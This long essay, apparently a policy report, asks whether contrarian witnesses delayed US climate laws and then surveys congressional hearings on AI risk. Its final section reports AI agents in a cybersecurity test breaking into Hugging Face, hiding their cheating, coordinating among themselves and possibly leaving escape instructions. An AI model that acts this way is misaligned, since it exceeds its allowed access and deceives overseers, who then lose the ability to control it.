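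Participants ended up about half a standard deviation less favourable to the behaviour that scientists recommended, in both attitude and intention, when nobody answered the denier than when someone did. Replying with facts and exposing the denier's technique each helped, by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and combining them was not clearly better than using either alone. In the climate experiment, the denier made people less favourable to acting on climate change but did not measurably change their intention to act.

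These experiments found no sign that replying backfires, even among American conservatives. The denier had a stronger influence on conservatives than on liberals, and exposing the denier's technique also helped conservatives more. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are less certain than the main result.

Tone may matter less than scientists fear. A later study of social media, *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, gives its main finding in its title. The format may matter more. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* warns that replying with another meme may be counter-productive, though this situation rarely arises in congressional hearings.

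The results favour a scientist accepting an invitation to testify. They compare a denier who is answered with one who is not, so they do not apply if the scientist's refusal would cancel the event. A congressional hearing normally goes ahead anyway, as Dana Rohrabacher's did in 1995 after Al Gore declined to appear. The scientist also has to reply while members are listening, but may have to give a five-minute opening statement before the contrarian speaks, and then depends on a member to ask a question that allows a reply.

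### Whether legislators would respond the same way

None of these experiments tested a hearing panel or recruited legislators or their staff. The participants were online volunteers and students, most of whom had little reason to care about the answer.

Members of Congress have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They know that the parties choose the witnesses, they have staff who can check a claim, and many hear about the same subject for years. But knowing how the comments were chosen did not protect Koehler's participants. Staff can help only if they know the field, and Congress no longer has the Office of Technology Assessment.

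Members also have stronger commitments, which may make them more prone to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already wants to believe and to look for faults in the rest. Koehler suggests that people with firm opinions may easily dismiss an expert they disagree with, especially one from a small minority. If so, a contrarian would have little effect on a committed Democrat, and a mainstream witness would have little effect on a committed Republican. The backfire that Bolsen and Druckman reported among sophisticated Republicans could also occur in Congress, because members follow politics more closely than almost anyone.

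Some behaviour at the hearings looks like motivated reasoning. In 1995, for example, Rohrabacher said the testimony had left him more sceptical. A paired panel may mainly give members like him an expert to quote in support of a position they already hold. The experiments on false balance do not capture this effect, because they measure what participants believe rather than what they can defend in public.

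The panel could matter more to members who have not decided, particularly if acting takes effort. Mireille Chiroleu-Assouline and Thomas Lyon modelled firms that cast doubt on science before legislators who face a fixed cost of making any decision, according to a summary by the Paris School of Economics. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a law is worth 10 if a danger is real and nothing if it is not, and the time and political trouble of passing it amount to 4. If a legislator sees a 50 percent chance of danger, the law's expected value is 5, so the legislator acts. If a firm lowers that estimate to 35 percent, the expected value falls to 3.5 and the legislator does not act, even though the firm has not convinced anyone that the danger is unreal.

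Researchers could fairly easily run a test that is closer to a real hearing. They could give committee staff from both parties the transcript of a real panel, replace the contrarian with a second mainstream witness in half the copies, and ask each reader what share of specialists accept the disputed claim. A third version could state the actual share at the top. Researchers could also ask the staff whether they would advise their member to support a bill, to see whether a mistaken impression of expert opinion changes that advice.

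## Whether contrarian testimony delayed climate legislation

Without an experiment on members of Congress or their staff, any estimate of how contrarian witnesses affected climate legislation has to come from votes, speeches and the order of events. For their testimony to have stopped a law from passing, it must have changed what some members were willing to do, either by persuading them or by giving them a public justification for a vote they already wanted to cast. Those members must also have held the deciding votes, and the law must have been likely to pass otherwise.

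Testimony can change votes without changing the outcome. A bill that lost five votes because of testimony but fell fifteen short would have failed anyway. Testimony can also matter without affecting any recorded vote, for example if sponsors weaken a bill or never introduce it because they expect colleagues to call the science doubtful. Researchers would struggle to detect that kind of effect.

The two best test cases are the Kyoto treaty in 1997 and the cap-and-trade bills of 2009 and 2010.

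### The Senate vote before Kyoto

In 1995, governments meeting in Berlin agreed that the next climate treaty would set binding limits only for developed countries. On 12 June 1997, six months before the Kyoto conference, Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a Senate resolution in response. It said the United States should not accept binding limits unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period, and should not sign anything that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate adopted the resolution, which had no legal force, on 25 July by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997).

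Neither condition depends on doubts about the science. The U.S. Senate even objected, in the text it adopted, that exempting developing countries is "inconsistent with the need for global action on climate change".

The Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) shows that the senators who voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution had very different views of the science. Hagel used contrarian testimony to justify his vote. He said that if anything had become clear at congressional hearings, "it is that the science is unclear". He cited Patrick Michaels on satellite data, which then seemed to show slight cooling. He quoted Richard Lindzen's testimony that ten years of research had failed to establish that warming was a significant problem, and John Christy's that catastrophic warming was "not now occurring". He also had a newspaper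 article by Fred Singer printed in the record.

Byrd spoke next and disagreed with Hagel about the science. He thought human activity was probably warming the planet and that the evidence was strong enough "to justify our taking some action and taking it now". He objected that the treaty would not limit China's emissions. He expected China to burn 42 percent of the world's coal by 2015, compared with 16 percent for the United States, and thought American industries would move to countries without limits.

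John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Senate that "the science is not at issue in this resolution" and said he intended to vote for it. He called its supporters a "strange hybrid" because some wanted a stronger treaty and others wanted none. Wendell Ford of Kentucky talked about miners and factory workers. Pat Roberts of Kansas warned farmers about limits on diesel fuel and on methane from cattle.

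The timing also makes it unlikely that testimony that summer won many votes. Senator Craig Thomas said at the start of the first of two hearings Hagel's subcommittee held on the treaty, on 19 June, that 61 senators had already joined the resolution, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). Michaels testified a week later. The resolution eventually had 65 sponsors, 45 Republicans and 20 Democrats, according to ProPublica's *S.RES.98*, so only about four senators can have signed on after hearing him. Contrarians had been testifying since 1989, and their earlier appearances might have influenced some of the first 61, but nobody has shown that they did.

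Most of the testimony at the two hearings was not about climate science. Of the twelve witnesses, only Michaels and Alan Robock, Maryland's state climatologist, were climate scientists. The others included representatives of manufacturers, Nebraska farmers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labour unions, which testified at both hearings. Hagel told the Senate that the AFL-CIO expected the treaty to eliminate at least 1.25 million jobs. A Democrat who distrusted industry lobbyists could still have taken a warning from the unions seriously.

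### Whether conservatives blocked ratification

McCright and Dunlap find the Kyoto vote puzzling because scientists increasingly agreed about warming and, in 1998 polls, a strong majority of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty. They conclude that the conservative movement, with its think tanks and the contrarian scientists allied with them, played "a decisive role" in preventing ratification. They argue that the movement changed the question in Congress from what to do about warming to whether warming was a problem.

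McCright and Dunlap's evidence shows that contrarians became much more visible. Besides counting testimony, they searched seven large newspapers for the five contrarians and for five eminent climate scientists, including James Hansen. In 1994, the contrarians appeared in one article and the eminent scientists in five. The contrarians appeared in more articles in 1995, and the two groups were about equal in 1996 and 1997. The count of testimony may be a little low, because it includes only one appearance by the five contrarians in 1997, and both Michaels and Lindzen testified to Senate committees that year.

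McCright and Dunlap do not show that this visibility changed any votes. They acknowledge several other causes: warming is slow and spread across the world, action looked expensive, industry and unions lobbied against it, and neither environmental groups nor congressional Democrats pushed very hard. They cannot measure how much each contributed. They also recognise that the polls count against part of their argument, because most of the public still thought warming was real after years of the campaign.

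The number of votes needed is an even bigger problem. Ratifying a treaty takes two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. At Kyoto the Clinton administration agreed to cut U.S. emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level for the years 2008 to 2012, but developing countries accepted no limits. The administration said it would not send the treaty to the Senate until developing countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, and the Senate never voted on it. To get 67 votes from the Senate of July 1997, Clinton would have needed at least 62 senators who had voted that month for a condition the treaty failed to meet.

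Without contrarian testimony, Hagel would have had to drop part of his speech, but he could have kept everything he said about China, jobs and energy prices. Byrd could have given the same speech. He later listed the resolution among his efforts to address climate change, on a page promoting a new climate bill. Contrarian testimony therefore probably did not decide what happened to Kyoto in the Senate, though it may have made some Republicans less interested in negotiating a better treaty.

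McCright and Dunlap have a better case about the years that followed. Several large companies, including BP and Ford, left the Global Climate Coalition between 1997 and 2000, and more and more businesses publicly accepted that warming was real, but the think tanks did not change their position. In 2002, White House documents about climate policy emphasized gaps in the science, much as the think tanks had. But President George W. Bush had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, so these arguments may have been used to defend his decision without having caused it.

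### Cap and trade in 2009 and 2010

The Waxman-Markey bill came much closer to becoming law. The House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, so it would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it.

Nanko and Coan argue that contrarians' disproportionate access to the main committee hearings gave them more potential to obstruct cap and trade, but the committees responsible for the bills still approved them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Waxman-Markey bill 33 to 25 in May 2009. That November, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee approved a similar bill 11 to 1 while its Republican members boycotted the vote. Testimony might still have helped opponents win concessions or influenced senators outside the committee, but Nanko and Coan's data on who testified are not enough to establish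 either.

The bill died in the full Senate, where opponents can block most legislation unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. In July 2010 the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote. In *Naming the Problem*, a study of the defeat, the Harvard political scientist Skocpol (2013) writes that by then no version had any prospect of coming close to 60 votes. Democrats and their two independent allies held 59 seats, so several Democrats must have been unwilling to support it. Skocpol points to states that produced coal or oil or got most of their electricity from coal. Their senators had good reason to worry about a cap, whatever they thought of Lindzen or Christy.

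Some environmentalists told Skocpol that cap and trade failed because of the recession, and others blamed President Obama for putting health reform first. She doubts that either explanation is enough, since health reform became law during the same recession and with the same Congress. Supporters of cap and trade relied on the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of large companies and environmental groups that negotiated a detailed plan and expected to win over some Republican senators, whereas health reformers had put more effort into organising outside Washington.

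Skocpol thinks the partnership's strategy suited an earlier Republican Party. Senator John McCain had repeatedly sponsored bills to limit carbon emissions and endorsed cap and trade as the 2008 Republican presidential candidate, but he withdrew his support along with the rest of his party. After the House vote, protesters from the conservative Tea Party movement confronted Democrats at local meetings, and advertisements warned of higher taxes and lost jobs. No Republican senator would support any version of the bill.

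Rocchi's *Climate Protagonists?*, an article in the *Stanford Law Review*, describes how companies in the partnership lobbied against the legislation while the partnership was promoting it. Some of the opposition therefore came from firms that had publicly accepted both the science and the policy.

Skocpol does include climate denial among the roots of Republican opposition. If she is right, contrarians mattered mainly by influencing the party and its voters over many years, and their appearances before the committees in 2009 were a small part of that influence.

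### What witnesses agreed and disagreed about

Liu and colleagues inferred from their count of testimony that Congress had heard about the scientific agreement, and that something else must explain why members disagreed. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that hearings left most members misinformed, but a weaker one against the idea that contrarians gave members political cover, because a member needs only one expert to quote.

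Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld looked for the source of the disagreement by coding what people said at 71 climate hearings from 2005 to 2008, including formal statements by members of Congress and witnesses. The percentages here come from their counts of statements.

| Claim | Statements disagreeing, 2005–06 | Statements disagreeing, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is real and human-caused | 22 of 98 (22%) | 19 of 169 (11%) |
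| Greenhouse gases cause climate change | 12 of 64 (19%) | 4 of 110 (4%) |
| The law should regulate carbon dioxide | 22 of 67 (33%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| Regulating carbon dioxide will not hurt the economy | 52 of 81 (64%) | 36 of 86 (42%) |

They concluded that by 2007 the science was "not a politically polarizing issue in the U.S. Congress", and that the dispute was over regulation and its cost. The division over cost did not follow party lines perfectly. Senator Barack Obama, who was worried about the coal industry in Illinois, was among those who warned of economic harm in 2005–06.

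The figures support the conclusion about cost quite well, but the growing agreement on science partly reflects a change in who was speaking. Democrats took control of both chambers in January 2007, and Republican members fell from 24 percent of the speakers to 5 percent. The number of statements denying that warming was real and human-caused fell only from 22 to 19, but their share halved because the number of statements on the other side doubled. Republicans who doubted the science could have continued to doubt it without saying so at a hearing.

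Two of the same researchers, with another colleague, drew a different lesson about policy from these hearings. In *Mapping the ideological networks of American climate politics*, Fisher, Leifeld and Iwaki (2012) reported that consensus had formed on the economic effects of regulation and the best way to regulate. Disagreement about the economy fell by about a third, but 42 percent is still far from consensus. The data also end in January 2009, before Congress took up Waxman-Markey.

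The 2012 paper also cites one of the few studies that link testimony to legislation. Burstein and Hirsh took a random sample of policy proposals in Congress and found that information about whether a policy would work affected its chance of becoming law. If that applies to climate bills, an economist, contrarian or not, who predicted that cap and trade would destroy jobs may have hurt its chances of passing more than a climatologist who questioned the temperature record.

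Agreement on the science did not last either. Its credibility became an issue again after Tea Party candidates did well in the 2010 elections, according to *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (Leifeld and Fisher, 2025). Leifeld and Fisher coded 1,150 testimonies from 2013 to early 2017 and found that polarisation rose and fell with domestic political fights and had little to do with extreme weather or international climate events. This fits the view that politicians play up disagreement when it helps them against opponents, since steadily hardening beliefs would have produced a steadier rise.

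### Lobbying, party cues and new members

Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, tried to estimate how much lobbying hurt Waxman-Markey. To work out what each company stood to gain or lose, they forecast the bill's effect on the value of publicly listed firms, then combined these forecasts with records of lobbying spending. They found that lobbying by firms that expected losses was more effective than lobbying by firms that expected gains. They calculated that lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

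"The social cost of lobbying over climate policy" (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates that lobbying lowered the Waxman-Markey bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion in 2018 dollars. Dividing $60 billion by 0.13 implies that the law would have been worth about $460 billion if passed. The 13-point estimate comes from a model of how firms compete for influence, not from direct measurement. It also covers everything lobbyists did, from drafting amendments to meeting members in private. If contrarian witnesses mattered only as one of the lobbyists' tools, they probably account for a small part of the 13 points. The estimate doesn't cover witnesses who testified without any help from lobbyists.

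Members also faced cruder forms of pressure than hearings. A U.S. House select committee found that they had received more than a dozen fraudulent letters questioning Waxman-Markey. Lobbyists had written the letters, which carried forged signatures from groups that included civil rights organisations. Such letters could make a member worry about voters at home without raising any question about the climate.

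Members of Congress seem to respond to voters on this issue. *Climate voting in the US Congress* (Vandeweerdt, Kerremans and Cohn, 2016) found that House members' votes on cap and trade were linked to public opinion after allowing for party, ideology, campaign money and interest groups. The link was weaker in the Senate. So contrarians could have affected votes indirectly, by making the public less concerned.

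But voters may have been listening mostly to politicians. In 2018 Merkley and Stecula compared organised doubt with party cues (signals about which position belongs to which party) as explanations for the divide among voters, and thought organised doubt was not enough to explain it. According to Leifeld and Fisher's summary of the finding, Republican voters took their cue from prominent Democrats and moved the other way. In that case, a Republican voter could have turned against climate policy in 2009 because Obama supported it, without hearing of any contrarian scientist. Contrarians may still have played a role, since people who have already taken a side like to have reasons for it.

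Mitt Romney's changes of position are also easier to explain by party pressure than by new evidence. According to Skocpol, Romney had signalled openness to cap and trade but turned against it while seeking the Republican nomination in 2008. Fisher and colleagues recount that in 2011 he still said humans were contributing to warming, and that conservative websites called this political suicide. He began questioning the human role on his way to winning the 2012 nomination, about four years after he had rejected the policy.

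Most members of Congress did not change in this way. Wilby (2026), in *A Hot Topic*, studied all 314 climate-related roll-call votes from 1973 to 2016 and built a hypothetical Congress in which polarisation could come only from members changing position. Such changes could not account for the widening gap between the parties, which came mainly from people closer to their party's position replacing moderates.

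This is fairly strong evidence against persuasion as the main cause of the divide. If contrarian witnesses had talked large numbers of members out of supporting climate policy, those members' own voting records would have changed. Wilby's results are less informative about a single close vote, which a few people like McCain can decide. Contrarians may also have influenced who got elected, if their arguments reached the voters and donors who choose Republican candidates.

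### Why money, witnesses and votes go together

Nanko and Coan found more contrarian witnesses where fossil fuel companies spent more on lobbying and campaigns. Even if members who asked for contrarian witnesses also voted against climate bills more often, that would not show that the witnesses influenced the votes, because the same pattern can appear when witnesses have no influence.

Suppose a hypothetical Congress has 100 members, half of them from coal districts. In coal districts, 80 percent of members ask for a contrarian witness and 80 percent vote against a climate bill. Elsewhere, both figures are 20 percent. Within each kind of district, the witness makes no difference to the vote.

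| Members | Voted no after asking for a contrarian | Voted no without asking for one |
|---|---|---|
| From coal districts | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| From other districts | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Overall, members who asked for a contrarian witness are more than twice as likely to vote no, entirely because of the districts they represent. Campaign donations would correlate with no votes in a similar way if coal companies gave mainly to members from coal districts.

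A researcher can account for this by comparing members from similar districts. It is much harder to account for what members privately believed before the hearing, how worried they were about a primary challenge, or whether they had already promised a donor their vote.

Better evidence would come from changes in testimony unrelated to politics. If a snowstorm cancelled a hearing with a contrarian witness, researchers could compare the committee's members with similar members who did attend such a hearing. Staff memos and members' private papers might also record what changed a vote. Researchers would still have very few cases to study, because only one comprehensive cap-and-trade bill has passed either chamber.

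### Persuasion, cover and an unsettled issue

The evidence that contrarian witnesses persuaded members is weak. Nearly all the sponsors of the Byrd-Hagel resolution had signed it before Michaels testified to Hagel's subcommittee. The committees that heard contrarians in 2009 approved the bills, and Wilby found that few members changed sides. Contrarians surely persuaded members sometimes, and Singer may have shaped Tom DeLay's view of ozone depletion, but DeLay was already a determined opponent of environmental regulation.

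There is much better evidence that contrarians supplied justification to members who had already decided. Hagel's speech is the clearest example. In another speech in the Congressional Record, a few days after the vote, the speaker insisted that "the science is not settled" and tried to rebut Kerry's scientific claims one by one. Contrarian claims also became more common in members' later speeches during the big policy fights, which fits the same pattern.

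A justification matters only if a member would have been hurt politically by voting without it. Most opponents of Kyoto and cap and trade would have suffered little without the scientific argument, because they could also cite jobs, energy bills and China. Even in the months before the Waxman-Markey vote, most speeches that mentioned climate change contained no contrarian claim. Some members from moderate districts may have needed the scientific argument more, but nobody has identified enough of them to have changed the outcome in the Senate.

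Contrarians may have had their largest effect by keeping the issue publicly unsettled, but this effect is also the hardest to measure. Some of their allies saw hearings as a way to do this. In 1997 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, invited Hagel to speak at a conference. In an introduction printed in the institute's *Global Warming Conference*, the host said the important thing before any vote on the treaty was for the Senate to build a coalition and "to shape public opinion", then praised the two hearings Hagel had organised.

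Hearings put contrarians on the official record and gave reporters a reason to quote them, and by 1995 newspapers were quoting them about as often as eminent climate scientists. If this made voters less concerned, it could have reduced House support for climate bills, since House votes are linked to public opinion. It could also have helped Republicans who doubted the science win nominations. Both effects are plausible, but advertising, talk radio and politicians were influencing the same voters, and nobody has separated the effect of testimony from theirs.

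Even people who blame the fossil fuel industry for American inaction on climate change usually describe testimony as part of a larger campaign. In *Naomi Oreskes Testimony*, Oreskes told senators that a major reason for the inaction was an organised campaign to sow doubt and prevent action. In a speech published by his office, Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that denial combined with political money ended serious bipartisan climate legislation after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which freed companies to spend without limit on elections (Office of Senator Whitehouse, 2025). Either could be right about the whole campaign even if contrarian testimony alone never deprived a bill of a majority.

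### The laws of 2022 and 2025

Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. Every Republican senator opposed it, and it passed the Senate 51 to 50 with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. Democrats used a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority. The law gave companies and households tax credits and other subsidies for clean energy instead of capping emissions, which avoided much of the argument over higher energy prices.

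Cap and trade could not pass the Senate in 2010 with 59 senators in the Democratic caucus, but subsidies passed in 2022 with 50. They passed because the procedure and the kind of law had changed and the Democratic caucus agreed to vote together, even though contrarian scientists had not given up and Republicans still opposed the policy. One of the last Democrats to agree was Joe Manchin, who held Byrd's old seat in West Virginia and whose main public objections had been about inflation and energy supply.

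In July 2025, with Republicans controlling both chambers and the presidency, Congress repealed part of the law. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50, this time with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The new law ended the tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. Republicans mostly argued about cost and the reliability of electricity. The Department of Energy's report by five contrarians cannot have influenced the vote, because it came out more than three weeks after the repeal became law.

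Neither vote depended on a dispute over whether humans were warming the planet. By 2019, leading Republicans on the House science committee had accepted a human role and invited a witness who agreed, but no Republican voted for the 2022 law. Removing contrarians from the hearing panels in 2009 might have had just as little effect on Republican votes.

The opposite argument is that contrarians helped divide the parties by telling Republicans for two decades that the danger was doubtful. Without that, a few more Republican senators might have supported a climate law in 2010 or 2022, and a law with votes from both parties would probably have been harder to repeal. The roll calls cannot rule this out, because the parties had already divided by the time of those votes.

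## Who has testified to Congress on AI risk since 2023

Congressional committees began hearing regularly about the possibility of an AI catastrophe in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In this section, an *AI risk researcher* is a witness who testifies that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, including people losing control of it. A *dismissive witness* tells legislators that this risk is negligible, speculative or a distraction. The second label applies regardless of motive or funding, but it excludes witnesses who accept the danger and oppose a particular law.

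### The Senate hearings of 2023

In 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They planned a series of hearings together. Blumenthal opened the first, on 16 May, by playing a fake recording of himself, made with voice-cloning software and a script written by ChatGPT.

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed hearing record, lists three witnesses, who testified under oath: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew.

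Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) began with the "tremendous possibilities" of safe AI. At the hearing, he also told senators that the technology could "go quite wrong" and proposed an agency to license the most powerful systems. Montgomery wanted rules too, but said "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation either" (CNN, 2023). When Blumenthal suggested that Altman's worst fear might be the loss of jobs, Altman talked about jobs, and Marcus pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was.

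Unusually for a sceptic, Marcus wanted stricter oversight than either executive did. Blumenthal introduced him as well known for challenging contemporary AI, and Marcus told senators that AI with general human abilities was not close. No witness that day argued for leaving the industry alone.

The second hearing, on 25 July, was the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) page lists three witnesses: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a co-author of the standard AI textbook; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the most cited researchers in the field; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. All three warned of catastrophe. Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become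 more powerful than us". Amodei was more worried about the next two or three years, when he thought AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Bengio said he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries but now thought it might take only a few years.

*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* collects the passages on existential risk for an online forum. Its compiler had expected a handful of quotations but found that the subject took up "a surprising amount" of the hearing. Nobody on the panel disputed the danger, and senators did not hear the opposing view until September.

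On 12 September, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the subcommittee that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction". He said that an AI system is a program limited by its training and inputs, and that people will always decide how much power to give it. The other two witnesses were not there to rebut him. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported licensing and wanted "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that transparency rules and ethical principles were half measures that would not stop companies from abusing the technology. The subcommittee would have had a direct argument about loss of control if it had put Dally on the July panel with Russell.

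The Senate Intelligence Committee missed a similar chance a week later. It heard from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world. The other two witnesses were a defence analyst and a political scientist who studies China.

The House Science Committee, under Frank Lucas, had held a broader discussion that June. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the witnesses as the head of the RAND Corporation, a venture capitalist, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, a Harvard fellow who works on responsible AI, and the director of a Georgetown research centre. Committees often aim for this mix of professions, but it doesn't ensure that any two witnesses will address the same question.

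### Former insiders in 2024

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from people who had left AI companies or their boards: Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, an adviser to a California technology policy group who had worked at Meta (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

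Saunders thought human-level AI might be only three years away and had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle it responsibly. Toner told senators that many people at the leading companies thought the technology could, at worst, lead to human extinction.

In March 2023 Mitchell and the three people with whom she had written a well-known critique of language models publicly warned against letting imagined AI apocalypses distract from the harm companies were already doing. Two of the other witnesses on the 2024 panel were worried about extinction, but the hearing did not become a debate between them and Mitchell, because the witnesses had come to discuss how to oversee the companies and all four wanted more oversight.

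### The race with China in 2025

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Ted Cruz of Texas became chair of its Commerce Committee. On 8 May, Altman, Smith and the heads of the chip company AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave testified at his hearing on winning the AI race. All four witnesses came from companies that sell AI or the equipment for it.

In 2023 Altman had suggested that an agency should be able to take away a company's licence, but by the 2025 hearing he opposed requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused him of "acting as if AI poses no major downside risks". Thezvi is a persistent critic of Altman, and leaving out a danger is different from denying it, so this testimony does not make Altman a dismissive witness. But a member who attended only the 2025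 hearing would have learned little about why he had once been worried.

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition with China, gave the subject much more time on 25 June. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records the chair, John Moolenaar, describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe".

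Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, told the committee that the United States could lose in two ways. It could "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook it, or it could carelessly let China steal its innovations. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said there were two races. One was the familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage, and the other was the race towards AI far beyond human ability, which Beall (2025) called "humanity against time and our own creation" in his written testimony. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and thought narrow talks with Beijing might become necessary. The remaining witness was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

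Mahnken and Beall were less opposed than they might appear. Mahnken said it was difficult or impossible to predict how AI would develop, but he did not deny the danger Beall described. Beall wanted deregulation and faster military adoption as well as safety tests.

Several members took up the warning. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Fox Business's *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation" and that Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked about trade-offs. The commentary *Congress Asks Better Questions* praised Beall for saying that advanced AI might make people "not just unemployed, but unemployable".

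That autumn, the debate was about who should regulate AI. Congress held four AI hearings in the week of 22 September, according to the law firm Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). At one, a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Darrell Issa considered whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Republicans' three witnesses, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and David Bray of the Stimson Center, all said it should, so that states would not stifle innovation. A few days earlier, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution had testified at a general hearing on the future of AI, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025).

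In December a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biological threats. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, said members had talked a lot about "all sorts of scary things" and asked a witness about "the good parts", as quoted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025).

### 2026 and the Hugging Face incident

The first half of 2026 was similar. In January a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told House members that "a few myths" were leading the United States towards a losing path against China, according to FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). In April the House Select Committee on the CCP heard from three more think tanks, listed in its *Select Committee to Hold Hearing on China’s Campaign* (2026). A Google executive, a start-up founder,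 the head of an association of leading AI companies and a policy analyst testified at a June hearing on AI and cybersecurity, according to Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

Some members were already uneasy. Newsday reported that at a House roundtable that spring, which had no formal testimony, the conversation "took a turn toward the existential" as each lawmaker described a different worry. In June, Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee that Congress "can no longer be a bystander", according to the committee's statement *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

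In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Senator Maria Cantwell raised the incident at a telecommunications hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). As the minority, they could not call such hearings themselves. They also sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape (Stanciuc, 2026).

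Senator Bernie Sanders also organised a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for 16 September (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The announced speakers were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Such a briefing lets senators ask basic questions without cameras, but leaves no public record of what anyone claimed. At a House hearing the following week, Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI described simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had escalated into crises (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*).

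The fullest public hearing took place on 30 September. Hawley, who now chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, called it "Rogue AI". He invited Altman, who declined. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists among the witnesses Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whose organisations test AI models for dangerous behaviour; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who runs the AI Futures Project, also testified.

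Painter told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for the test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it. Hobbhahn called such incidents "our warning shots". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that they had already been doing so for a year.

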